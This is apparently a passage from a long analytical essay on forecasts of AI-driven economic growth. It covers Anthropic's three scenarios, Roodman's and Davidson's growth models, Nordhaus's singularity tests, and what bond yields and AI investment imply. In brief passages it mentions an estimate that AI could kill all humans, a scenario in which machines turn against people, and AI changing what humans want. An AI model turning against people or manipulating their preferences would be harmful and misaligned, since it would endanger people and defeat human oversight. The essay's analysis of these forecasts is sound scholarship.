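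The model also ignores demand, as Nolan points out. In the extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations falls 31 percent below its no-AI path. These workers would presumably spend less, and businesses that depend on them would lay off staff, but the model can't capture either effect. Moll names five conditions for an AI growth explosion, two of which concern demand. People must keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and there must be enough overall demand to absorb the extra output. The other three are unusually fast diffusion, automated research, and no cyber incident serious enough to scare off users and investors.

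Axios points out that the scenarios also omit political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Most of the omitted factors would lower growth. The scenarios are probably too cautious about research and too optimistic about how smoothly an economy can expand by a third.

### Institutions that carry on unchanged

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, makes the more basic criticism that economists who write about a world with AGI change a few parameters and assume, often without noticing, that society keeps its present structure. For example, most models take property rights as given, but a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and it lasts only while somebody with enough power enforces it.

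He gives several other examples. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on their own goals, economists would have to count that spending as consumption. Very capable AI might also change what people want, as parents change what a five-year-old wants. And because AI systems can be copied and merged, it may be unclear how many competitors a market has.

Kulveit calculates that if a forecast rests on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 0.6 percent of the time. This figure is too low because the calculation treats the assumptions as independent. A society that still enforces property rights, for example, will probably keep its other institutions too. If the ten assumptions were always either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 60 percent.

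The essay predates the Anthropic paper and names Acemoglu's estimate as one of its targets. Kulveit has also singled out Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. His objection hardly applies to the paper's modest scenario, in which AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks, but it still applies to the extreme scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and the government does nothing. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up cognitive workers' losses, which is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Whether any government could arrange this within four years is an institutional question, which they say is beyond their framework.

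Kulveit does not object to narrow models whose authors state the limits clearly, and this paper lists politics and catastrophic risk among its omissions. He worries more that headlines will repeat the results without the limits. The extreme scenario's figure of a $44 trillion economy is already at risk of being reported that way.

An economist who commented on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* agrees with most of it and blames academic publishing. The commenter writes that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to established ones are much easier to publish. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, published forecasts will lean towards futures that resemble the present.

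### Singularity and extinction

The day before Anthropic released the scenarios, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocks the company for omitting this outcome. At its most extreme settings, the online tool shows an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and the model covers less than four years, so they don't contradict each other. Still, the three scenarios don't cover the full range of what Anthropic's staff expect.

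*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts several futures for American GDP per head. In one, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Two others follow from a singularity, in which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. In the first of these, machines end scarcity and income rises sharply. In the second, machines turn against people and humanity dies out, so income falls to zero.

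Wynne and Derr give no probabilities either, but they write that little evidence supports putting much weight on either singularity outcome, and they call the 0.3 points more reasonable. Although their range is as wide as possible, they commit to more than Korinek and colleagues do. No result would count against the Anthropic set, but several years of 8 percent growth would count against Wynne and Derr's judgement.

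### Whether the scenarios can be wrong

If GDP in 2030 turned out to be 30 percent above any plausible no-AI path, a forecaster who had given that outcome a 40 percent chance would score much better than one who had given it 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues gave no probability, so nobody can score them this way.

Korinek and colleagues reply that the scenarios are meant to make assumptions comparable, not to predict growth. Two economists who disagree about growth can use the model to find out whether they disagree about diffusion or about the gain per task. Korinek and colleagues add that all of these quantities are measurable, so we will eventually be able to tell from the data which scenario we are in.

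This is a good defence of the model because its conditional forecasts can fail. If AI performs 12 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030 and makes that work 57 percent more productive, TFP should be about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. But nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without AI. If growth without AI were 2.5 percent a year instead of the assumed 2, GDP would be almost 2 percent higher by 2030, which is more than AI's contribution in the modest scenario. Economists therefore cannot use GDP statistics to distinguish the modest scenario from one in which AI has no effect.

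The timing makes testing harder. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. For the level of GDP this is roughly right, but growth rates separate sooner. The paper's equations imply approximately these values:

| Measure | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed by AI, start of 2028 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| GDP against the no-AI path, start of 2028 | +1% | +2.5% | +6.5% |
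| GDP growth during 2027 | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Growth of 6 percent would stand out from ordinary fluctuations, which could easily hide the difference between 2 and 3 percent. The United States has reached 6 percent only once since 1984, in the rebound from the pandemic. The extreme scenario could therefore be ruled out by early 2028, while choosing between the other two would take longer. Supporters of the extreme scenario could propose a later start, but they would have to admit that the original path was wrong.

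### Planning without probabilities

Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that scenarios are partly for planning, and that people have some control over which future happens. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise advise governments to prepare for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences instead of debating precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

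Scenarios without probabilities work while preparation is cheap, as when a government writes a plan for 12 percent unemployment. But a benefit system that could handle that much unemployment would be expensive, and a finance ministry would want to know whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent before building it. Calling a scenario plausible already implies a rough probability.

Sarma and colleagues more usefully suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for reconsidering a plan. One of their triggers is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. For Anthropic's scenarios, a trigger could be AI performing 7 percent of the economy's tasks by the start of 2028. Triggers reduce the need for probabilities now, provided governments can still act in time after a trigger is reached. In the extreme scenario, they would have about two years to act.

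Imas distrusts point forecasts for a different reason. He argues that economists are uncertain about which model applies, as well as about the numbers to put into it. Full automation leads to 18 percent growth in one of the models in the previous sections and infinite output in another, which supports his argument. But this uncertainty is a reason to spread probability over several models rather than withhold it. Imas and Moll must have done this in some form before they bet that American growth will stay below 15 percent. The Anthropic scenarios do not capture the uncertainty about models, because all three use the same model with the same elasticity of substitution.

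### The climate precedent

Climate scientists had a similar dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, had published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to give any of them a probability. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that this left policymakers to guess the probabilities themselves, although the experts who built the scenarios were better placed to judge. He also showed that treating all scenarios as equally likely doesn't solve this, because the estimated odds of severe warming then depend on which scenarios are in the set.

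Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations. Society's future happens only once and depends on choices that people have yet to make. In their view, assigning probabilities to it would make expert opinion look more scientific than it is.

Later events supported Schneider. RCP8.5, a newer scenario with very high emissions, had no probability attached, yet many researchers and journalists treated it as the expected result of business as usual. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that its purpose had been to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is also weaker for AI, because their scenarios covered a century of human choices and Anthropic's cover less than four years.

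Economists have been willing to attach probabilities to AI scenarios. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 14 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, and some warned that such progress could also lower GDP through war, social unrest or people leaving the workforce. The 14 percent does not apply to Anthropic's extreme scenario, which is defined differently. But well over a dozen economists commented on Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic could ask each of them how likely its three scenarios are.

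## What the record of past growth can and cannot rule out

Past growth is one starting point for putting probabilities on AI scenarios, but two long trends give very different forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and extending that trend gives 2 percent growth in 2100. Growth of world output has sped up over thousands of years, and extending that curve gives infinite output before 2050. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future are largely about how to read this history, more than about the technology.

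### How economists estimate the two trends

For the first trend, economists plot the logarithm of income per person against time and fit a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. The starting year hardly matters. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gets 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gets about 2 percent since 1870. Electricity, engines and computers all spread during those years without changing the slope for long. (Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that steady automation by such machines was what kept growth going.)

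The second trend comes from estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Roodman fits an equation in which a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate of world output = s × (world output)^B

If B were zero, the growth rate would be constant. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, and output would become infinite in a finite time. Roodman adds random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, can delay an invention by centuries, and finds a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance that growth will reach 30 percent by 2043.

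Roodman takes the result as a sign that output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He does not expect output to become infinite. In an abstract of an earlier draft, he writes that an explosion can turn into an implosion once the model includes natural resources.

The date depends heavily on how much weight the last few decades get. Without the random shocks, Roodman's equation implies:

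years until infinite output = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

An explosion in 2047, 28 years after his data end in 2019, would require growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. The world economy was actually growing at about 3 percent, and starting from that rate moves the explosion to about 2080. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, arrives at a similar delay of 20 to 40 years by arguing that slow growth tends to persist. If B were estimated only from American income per person since 1870, it would be about zero, and the explosion would never come.

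Roodman reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. With good calibration, only a fifth of them would fall there, so the model's ranges were too wide for the past. Yet under the same model, the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69. That figure depends on the equation continuing to hold, which is the main thing in doubt.

Similar equations have failed before. The economist Michael Kremer found that population growth had risen with population for most of the last million years. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay on Roodman's model, points out that this relationship broke down a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Roodman's to 2,000 years of population data and predicted infinite population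 on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked within a decade and has since fallen to about 1 percent a year. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier case from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams concluded from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

These failures don't rule out another acceleration in growth, but they show that a fitted curve is a poor way to predict dates, because the process behind the curve can change.

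### Davidson's argument

Davidson offers one explanation for both trends. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 this loop broke in the leading economies, because people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Since then the number of researchers has kept growing, but ideas have become harder to find, and the two have roughly offset each other. If AI could replace people in production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems and the loop would start again.

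He concludes that world growth above 30 percent a year is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He also finds stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers. History shows only that growth need not stay near 2 percent. The case for 30 percent depends on AI being able to replace people very broadly, which past growth figures cannot establish.

Another reason not to treat the steady trend as a law is that Roodman finds no simple theory that explains it. Population growth is the most natural candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth of income per person barely changed.

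Davidson would rely more on the steady trend for the near future and more on the accelerating one for later decades. A crude calculation supports this. Suppose the 150 years of steady growth so far are equally likely to be any fraction of the trend's total duration. The chance that the trend ends within the next t years is then t/(150 + t), which is 6 percent for ten years and a third for 75. These probabilities include every kind of break, such as a slowdown or a rise to 4 percent, so the chance of 30 percent growth on these grounds alone is much smaller.

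### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, accepts in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that growth sped up a great deal. American income per person is about 100 times what people need to avoid starvation. At 2 percent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years, so if growth had always been that fast, Americans in the 1790s would have been starving. Earlier growth must therefore have been slower, however poor the early data are. But a single jump in growth in the nineteenth century would also fit this evidence, and a single jump is a much weaker basis for extrapolation than a steady acceleration.

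Davidson reasons that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent has some precedent. Jones replies that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. He argues that the record instead supports an increase of about three percentage points.

Even for the Industrial Revolution, it matters whether growth rates are compared by ratio or by difference. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites estimates that productivity growth in England rose from about 2 percent to 5 percent per decade between 1760 and 1840, or from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year. Adding the same difference to today's American growth of 2 percent gives 2.3 percent, while applying the same ratio gives 5 percent. Growth kept rising after 1840, so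 a longer period gives larger figures. Still, AI could match the early Industrial Revolution by either measure without bringing explosive growth or reaching the 20 to 30 percent growth that some authors use to define transformative AI.

Davidson answers by imagining a debate in 1600. An economist who trusted only differences would have ruled out the 3 percent growth that came later. This is a fair reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth. But Davidson chose the example knowing how it turned out, and Adams's forecast is an equally good example of the opposite mistake.

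Jones writes that 25 years of 30 percent annual growth would make people 1,000 times richer. Since Americans are now about 100 times above starvation level, he concludes that those 25 years would have to contain all the gains in human history ten times over. The correct multiple is 1.3^25, or about 706; Jones gets 1,000 by rounding the doubling time down to 2.5 years from just over 2.6. The larger problem is that multiples compound. Two successive hundredfold rises make people 10,000 times richer, not 200 times, an error that counting doublings avoids.

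| Change in income per person | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From starvation level to the United States today | 100 | 6.6 |
| 150 years at 2 percent | 20 | 4.3 |
| 10 years at 30 percent | 14 | 3.8 |
| 25 years at 30 percent | 706 | 9.5 |

By this measure, 25 years at 30 percent would repeat all past gains in living standards about 1.4 times, not ten. Davidson made a different correction, arguing that much early progress went into feeding more people instead of making each person richer. Jones conceded that his comparison "may have been overstated" and wrote that a decade of 30 percent growth seems more plausible to him than sustained growth at that rate. Even one such decade would double living standards nearly as many times as they have doubled in the United States since 1870.

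Jones and Davidson also disagree about bottlenecks. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50 percent, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple. The difference comes from how they model weak links. If nobody moves to other tasks, Davidson's result follows from an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds, while Jones's implies about 0.37. Spread over ten years, Davidson's gain amounts to growth of about 15 percent a year and Jones's to about 4 percent.

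Jones, like Clancy, points out that past machines improved enormously without speeding up growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent. Besiroglu's answer to Clancy, that such machines did only narrow jobs, applies here too.

### How long new technologies take

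Jones also objects that growth this fast would require firms to replace their equipment every few years, even as the owners and workers who stood to lose from this tried to stop it. He points out that most people live in countries that do not yet fully use existing technology.

Electric motors are the standard example of such delays. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, and many factory owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, though that often meant a new building. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. Computers followed a similar pattern. Intel began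 selling microprocessors in 1971, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had reorganised ordering, stock-keeping and much of their office work.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, expect AI to need the same kind of reorganisation. Firms have to invest in new procedures, skills and relations with suppliers before they get the full benefit of AI, so they use it for less than it can already do. But companies already own the computers and networks that deliver AI, so they can skip the equivalent of wiring the factory. AI may also do some of the reorganising, since Bontadini and colleagues think firms can increasingly automate coordination.

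The lag of 25 to 40 years therefore shouldn't be applied to AI unchanged. A much shorter lag seems likely for office work, while the old lags are a better guide for work that needs robots, power plants or new buildings. A lag also affects only when the gains arrive. Aghion and Bunel put the eventual gains from electricity and computers at about one percentage point of growth a year. Weak productivity figures today are consistent with a late boom of that size, but they are no reason to expect a larger one.

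### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed several tests for such signs. The theory behind them assumes that machines improve at a steady exponential rate and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, so that machines can easily make up for scarce workers. Capital then earns a growing share of income, and growth keeps accelerating. The forum discussion summarises six of the tests:

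| If explosive growth is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising about 0.5% a year | Passed, but roughly 100 years away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, costs fell slowly | Failed |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Failed |
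| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising | Passed, but over 100 years away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Two of the four failed tests are weaker evidence for this than they look, because his predictions do not hold in other models of explosive growth. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse. Capital may also shrink relative to output, because each machine would probably produce more in an economy that no longer needed workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* leaves out the capital test for this reason.

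*Data-Driven Automation* shows that a growth explosion is possible without Nordhaus's assumption about substitution. Measuring an elasticity of substitution below one today therefore would not rule out an explosion.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. As of 1 July 2026, it rated six as neutral, including growth in output, TFP and labour productivity. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information technology in the capital stock gave mild evidence of a transformation. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets gave strong evidence. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

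For each indicator, the Lab estimates a trend from data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010. A result in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and any other result in the top 20 percent counts as mild. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise, and the Lab's own notes say that both indicators rated strong did so. The Lab deliberately treats persistence as evidence, but a trend that began before modern AI does not show that AI has changed anything.

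Bontadini and colleagues add that capital's share can mislead in both directions. It may stay low while firms are still reorganising, which hides how much AI will eventually replace. It may also rise because a few AI developers earn a great deal, even if other businesses have hardly changed. In addition, when firms rent AI through the cloud, national accounts often record the rent as a running cost rather than as capital. Productivity growth is the hardest of Nordhaus's tests to explain away, since explosive growth cannot happen without it, but it may be among the last to give a signal.

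### How wide a forecast should be without AI

Even without AI, nobody knows how fast economies will grow this century. Davidson discusses a survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus in which experts forecast average growth of world income per person up to 2100. The mean was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, which Davidson says fits them well, the 80 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 3.5 percent and the 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 3.9. Over 90 years, growth within the 90 percent interval would multiply average income by between 1.3 and about 30.

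All the experts surveyed thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent. Davidson notes that they were shown growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, were not asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. These are good reasons to assign somewhat more probability to very high growth, but not to move the middle of the forecast.

Booms and recessions explain very little of this range. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from the underlying rate by 2 percentage points, independently of other years. Average growth over 90 years would then typically differ from that rate by only 2/√90, or about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the experts' uncertainty is about the underlying rate. Over ten years, the typical difference would be 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. An 80 percent interval for average American growth over ten years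 is therefore too narrow if it extends less than about 0.8 points either side of the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the underlying rate exactly.

Adding the experts' uncertainty about the underlying rate gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a decade. That uncertainty is generous for a country as steady as the United States. The 90 percent interval without AI runs from roughly zero to 4 percent, around a mean of 2 percent. Acemoglu estimates only AI's contribution, about 0.1 points of extra GDP growth, so his estimate is not falsely precise, but growth data could not confirm it. The 2.5 percent that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect by 2030 is well within what could happen without AI. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent for the next 10 to 15 years is at or above the upper end of the interval, so a decade of such growth would be real evidence that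 something had changed.

A range from zero to 30 percent is needlessly broad if the forecaster doesn't say which parts are more likely. Spreading the probability evenly puts 87 percent on growth above 4 percent a year, which the United States has not sustained for long in 150 years. A forecaster could keep the whole range and still make a useful forecast by giving its parts different probabilities. The crude calculation above gave a 6 percent chance that steady growth ends within ten years. A forecaster who thinks AI makes such a break three times as likely would still put about four fifths of the probability on steady growth, and would divide the rest among stagnation, growth of 4 or 5 percent, and explosive growth.

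## What interest rates, share prices and investment imply

Long-term interest rates are another source of growth forecasts, made by investors with money at stake. Anyone who lends money for 30 years has to judge how rich people will be when the borrower repays it. If investors were confident that explosive growth was coming soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be far higher than they are.

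### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Twenty years of 30 percent growth would make them 190 times as rich. Somebody who borrowed $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 2.75 percent would owe about $226,000 in today's money, which would be trivial on such an income. If many people wanted to borrow on these terms, lenders could charge far more. Companies would also compete for the same savings, because capital earns more in a fast-growing economy. Economists summarise the savers' side in a formula:

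real interest rate = impatience + growth of consumption / ψ

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set impatience, the preference for spending now rather than later, at 1 percent, and ψ, the willingness to shift spending over time, at 1. The real interest rate is then 2 percent if consumption grows by 1 percent, and 31 percent if it grows by 30 percent. The risk of human extinction also raises the rate, because people save less when they may not live to spend their savings.

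Those figures assume that everyone is certain about growth. If investors instead see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 percent in ten years' time and stay there for twenty years, the yearly yield on a 30-year bond rises by only 0.35 points. Average expected growth over the 30 years rises by 1.6 points, and the formula seems to imply that the yield should rise as much. It rises less because the bond pays the same amount whether or not growth explodes, and people who are over 100 times richer than they would otherwise be barely value the payment. To an investor, a 10 percent chance of explosive growth is therefore much like a 10 percent chance that the bond pays nothing. That cuts the bond's price by about 10 percent, which works out to 0.35 points of yield a year over 30 years.

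The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, with ψ at 1.

| Chance of 30 percent growth | Rise in 10-year real yield if growth jumps in 5 years, points | Rise in 30-year real yield if growth jumps in 10 years, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 12 | 16 |

Bond yields are thus a good test of confident forecasts of explosive growth and a poor test of small probabilities.

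### Whether rates follow growth in practice

Chow and colleagues checked the link by comparing professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts from 89 countries with real interest rates. Where possible, they took these rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, or 0.53 on average. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

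The evidence that real interest rates rise with expected growth is convincing, but changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, to keep noisy data from distorting the results. At 0.53 points per point of expected growth, a jump from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 points to the real rate, but that jump is more than fifty times larger than any change they included.

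Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, noting that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The first possibility still allows for a sizeable chance of transformative AI, since a 10 percent chance would have added only about a third of a percentage point to 30-year yields.

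Real rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. His conclusion is narrower than the one from 2023. He thinks investors do not expect 30 percent growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, but he would find it hard to tell from rates whether they expect 5 percent. The estimate of 0.53 supports him, because growth of 5 percent instead of 2 would add about 1.6 points to rates. Long-term rates have risen by roughly twice that since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mainly to monetary policy.

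*AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares today with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and left output per hour 14 percent above its earlier trend after about eight years. By that comparison, real interest rates are lower now than they would be in a lasting boom. Investors may therefore not fully expect even a repeat of the 1990s.

### Why yields fall when companies release new models

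If good news about AI raises expected growth, it should also raise bond yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. Its latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on some American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

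To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 random sets of dates. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result as extreme as the real one came up about 4 percent of the time using 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time using 30. The evidence is stronger for releases that were good news about AI. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of general AI moved closer. That happened around 17 releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated in those. Around the other 13, the forecast moved further away and yields showed no clear change. The paper's first version used only releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the good-news releases of 2025.

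In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or consider an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, less likely. If slower growth were the whole explanation, each release would have cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. All 30 releases together would have cut it by 1.5 points, which is three quarters of normal growth in American income per person. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

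One is that the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The economist Scott Sumner finds the assumptions about income distribution in such models implausible. These assumptions matter a great deal, because an earlier model by Maresca, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. It assumes that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand.

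Ricardo Caballero instead suggests that AI enriches wealthy households, which save more of their income and so push rates down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The evidence for this is weak so far. If investors thought the government was less likely to default, insurance against default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in its price.

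The timing of the fall is a reason for caution, because yields start to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when only a few outsiders could have tried the model. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) looks at three-day windows around 26 of these releases and finds that the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, or about 0.01 per release. The neutral rate is a different measure from yields, so the results are not strictly comparable, but little of the effect seems to come at the release itself.

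Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields rise around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The average effect of AI news therefore depends on which releases a study includes. Together, these studies make it likely that bond investors respond to AI, but they do not establish whether investors expect it to raise growth.

### Share prices

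Nvidia's share price may look like a more direct measure of confidence in AI than a bond yield, but it is harder to interpret. A share's value depends on future profits and on the interest rate investors use to discount them, and faster growth raises both. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, a standard formula gives:

share price / yearly dividend = 1 / (interest rate − growth rate)

Suppose impatience is 1 percent and ψ is 0.5. If expected growth rises from 2 to 5 percent, the interest rate rises from 5 to 11 percent, and shares fall from 33 times dividends to 17 times. If ψ is 1, the effects of faster growth and higher interest rates cancel out, and if it is above 1, shares rise. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft reverses this condition, although its example is right.) Economists disagree about whether ψ is above or below 1, so they cannot say whether faster growth should raise or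 lower the market as a whole.

An individual company's share price also depends on who gets the profits. An AI company could become extremely valuable by taking business from other firms while total output hardly changed. Output could also grow rapidly while competition, taxes or nationalisation left the company's shareholders with little. The most successful developer might not be listed on a stock exchange, and extinction would make every share worthless. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction around the 30 releases in either Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

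### The investment puzzle

Companies that expected AI to do most of the world's work should be spending enormous sums to build it before their rivals. *GATE*, which models how spending on computing drives automation, puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This is 77 percent more than in 2025 but only about 3 percent of the model's figure, even though it includes spending unrelated to AI.

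The model's figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and under full automation much of that could go to whoever owns the machines. Epoch AI tested two reasons why real investors might spend less. Assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changes the model's investment figure for 2025. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks lowers investment to about 15 percent of world output, or $16 trillion, which is still over twenty times what the four companies planned.

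Limited supply probably explains more. Nobody could have bought $25 trillion of chips and data centres in 2025, because the factories to make them did not exist. *GATE* treats rapid expansion as more expensive, but evidently not by enough to reflect this limit. If the four companies kept raising their spending by 77 percent a year, it would reach $25 trillion in about six years.

Epoch AI's other possible explanations for the gap include expected regulation, punitive taxes, the unknown cost of robots and investors' habit of assuming that life will go on as normal. It does not choose a main cause, but it treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems to put too much trust in the model. Epoch AI itself does not believe the growth rate that the same run gives for 2027, so the investment figure deserves similar doubt.

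A rough calculation from an investor's point of view helps explain the gap. Suppose AI companies could keep a tenth of the $50 trillion, or $5 trillion a year. For investors who require a 10 percent return, that income would be worth $50 trillion when it begins. If it begins in ten years, it is worth $19 trillion today, or $1.9 trillion if there is only a one-in-ten chance of it, which is less than three years of the four companies' planned spending. Present investment could therefore make sense even if the chance of full automation is small. It could also make sense if there is no chance at all, as long as ordinary sales of AI services can pay for the data centres.

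Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which AI investment and the industry's own forecasts together imply high, though very uncertain, expected GDP growth. Bond yields suggest more modest expectations. Both measures could be accurate, since a few convinced executives can decide to build data centres, while government bond yields reflect the views of everyone who trades the bonds.

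### What low rates rule out

Investors may not have thought about explosive growth, though this was easier to believe in January 2023 than it is now. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini described a hypothetical 2028 economy in which AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. The essay was widely read and share prices fell at about the same time, as Halperin and his host discuss on the Mercatus Center podcast, but nobody has shown that the essay caused the fall. Investors are clearly paying attention to AI, but they could still be wrong about it.

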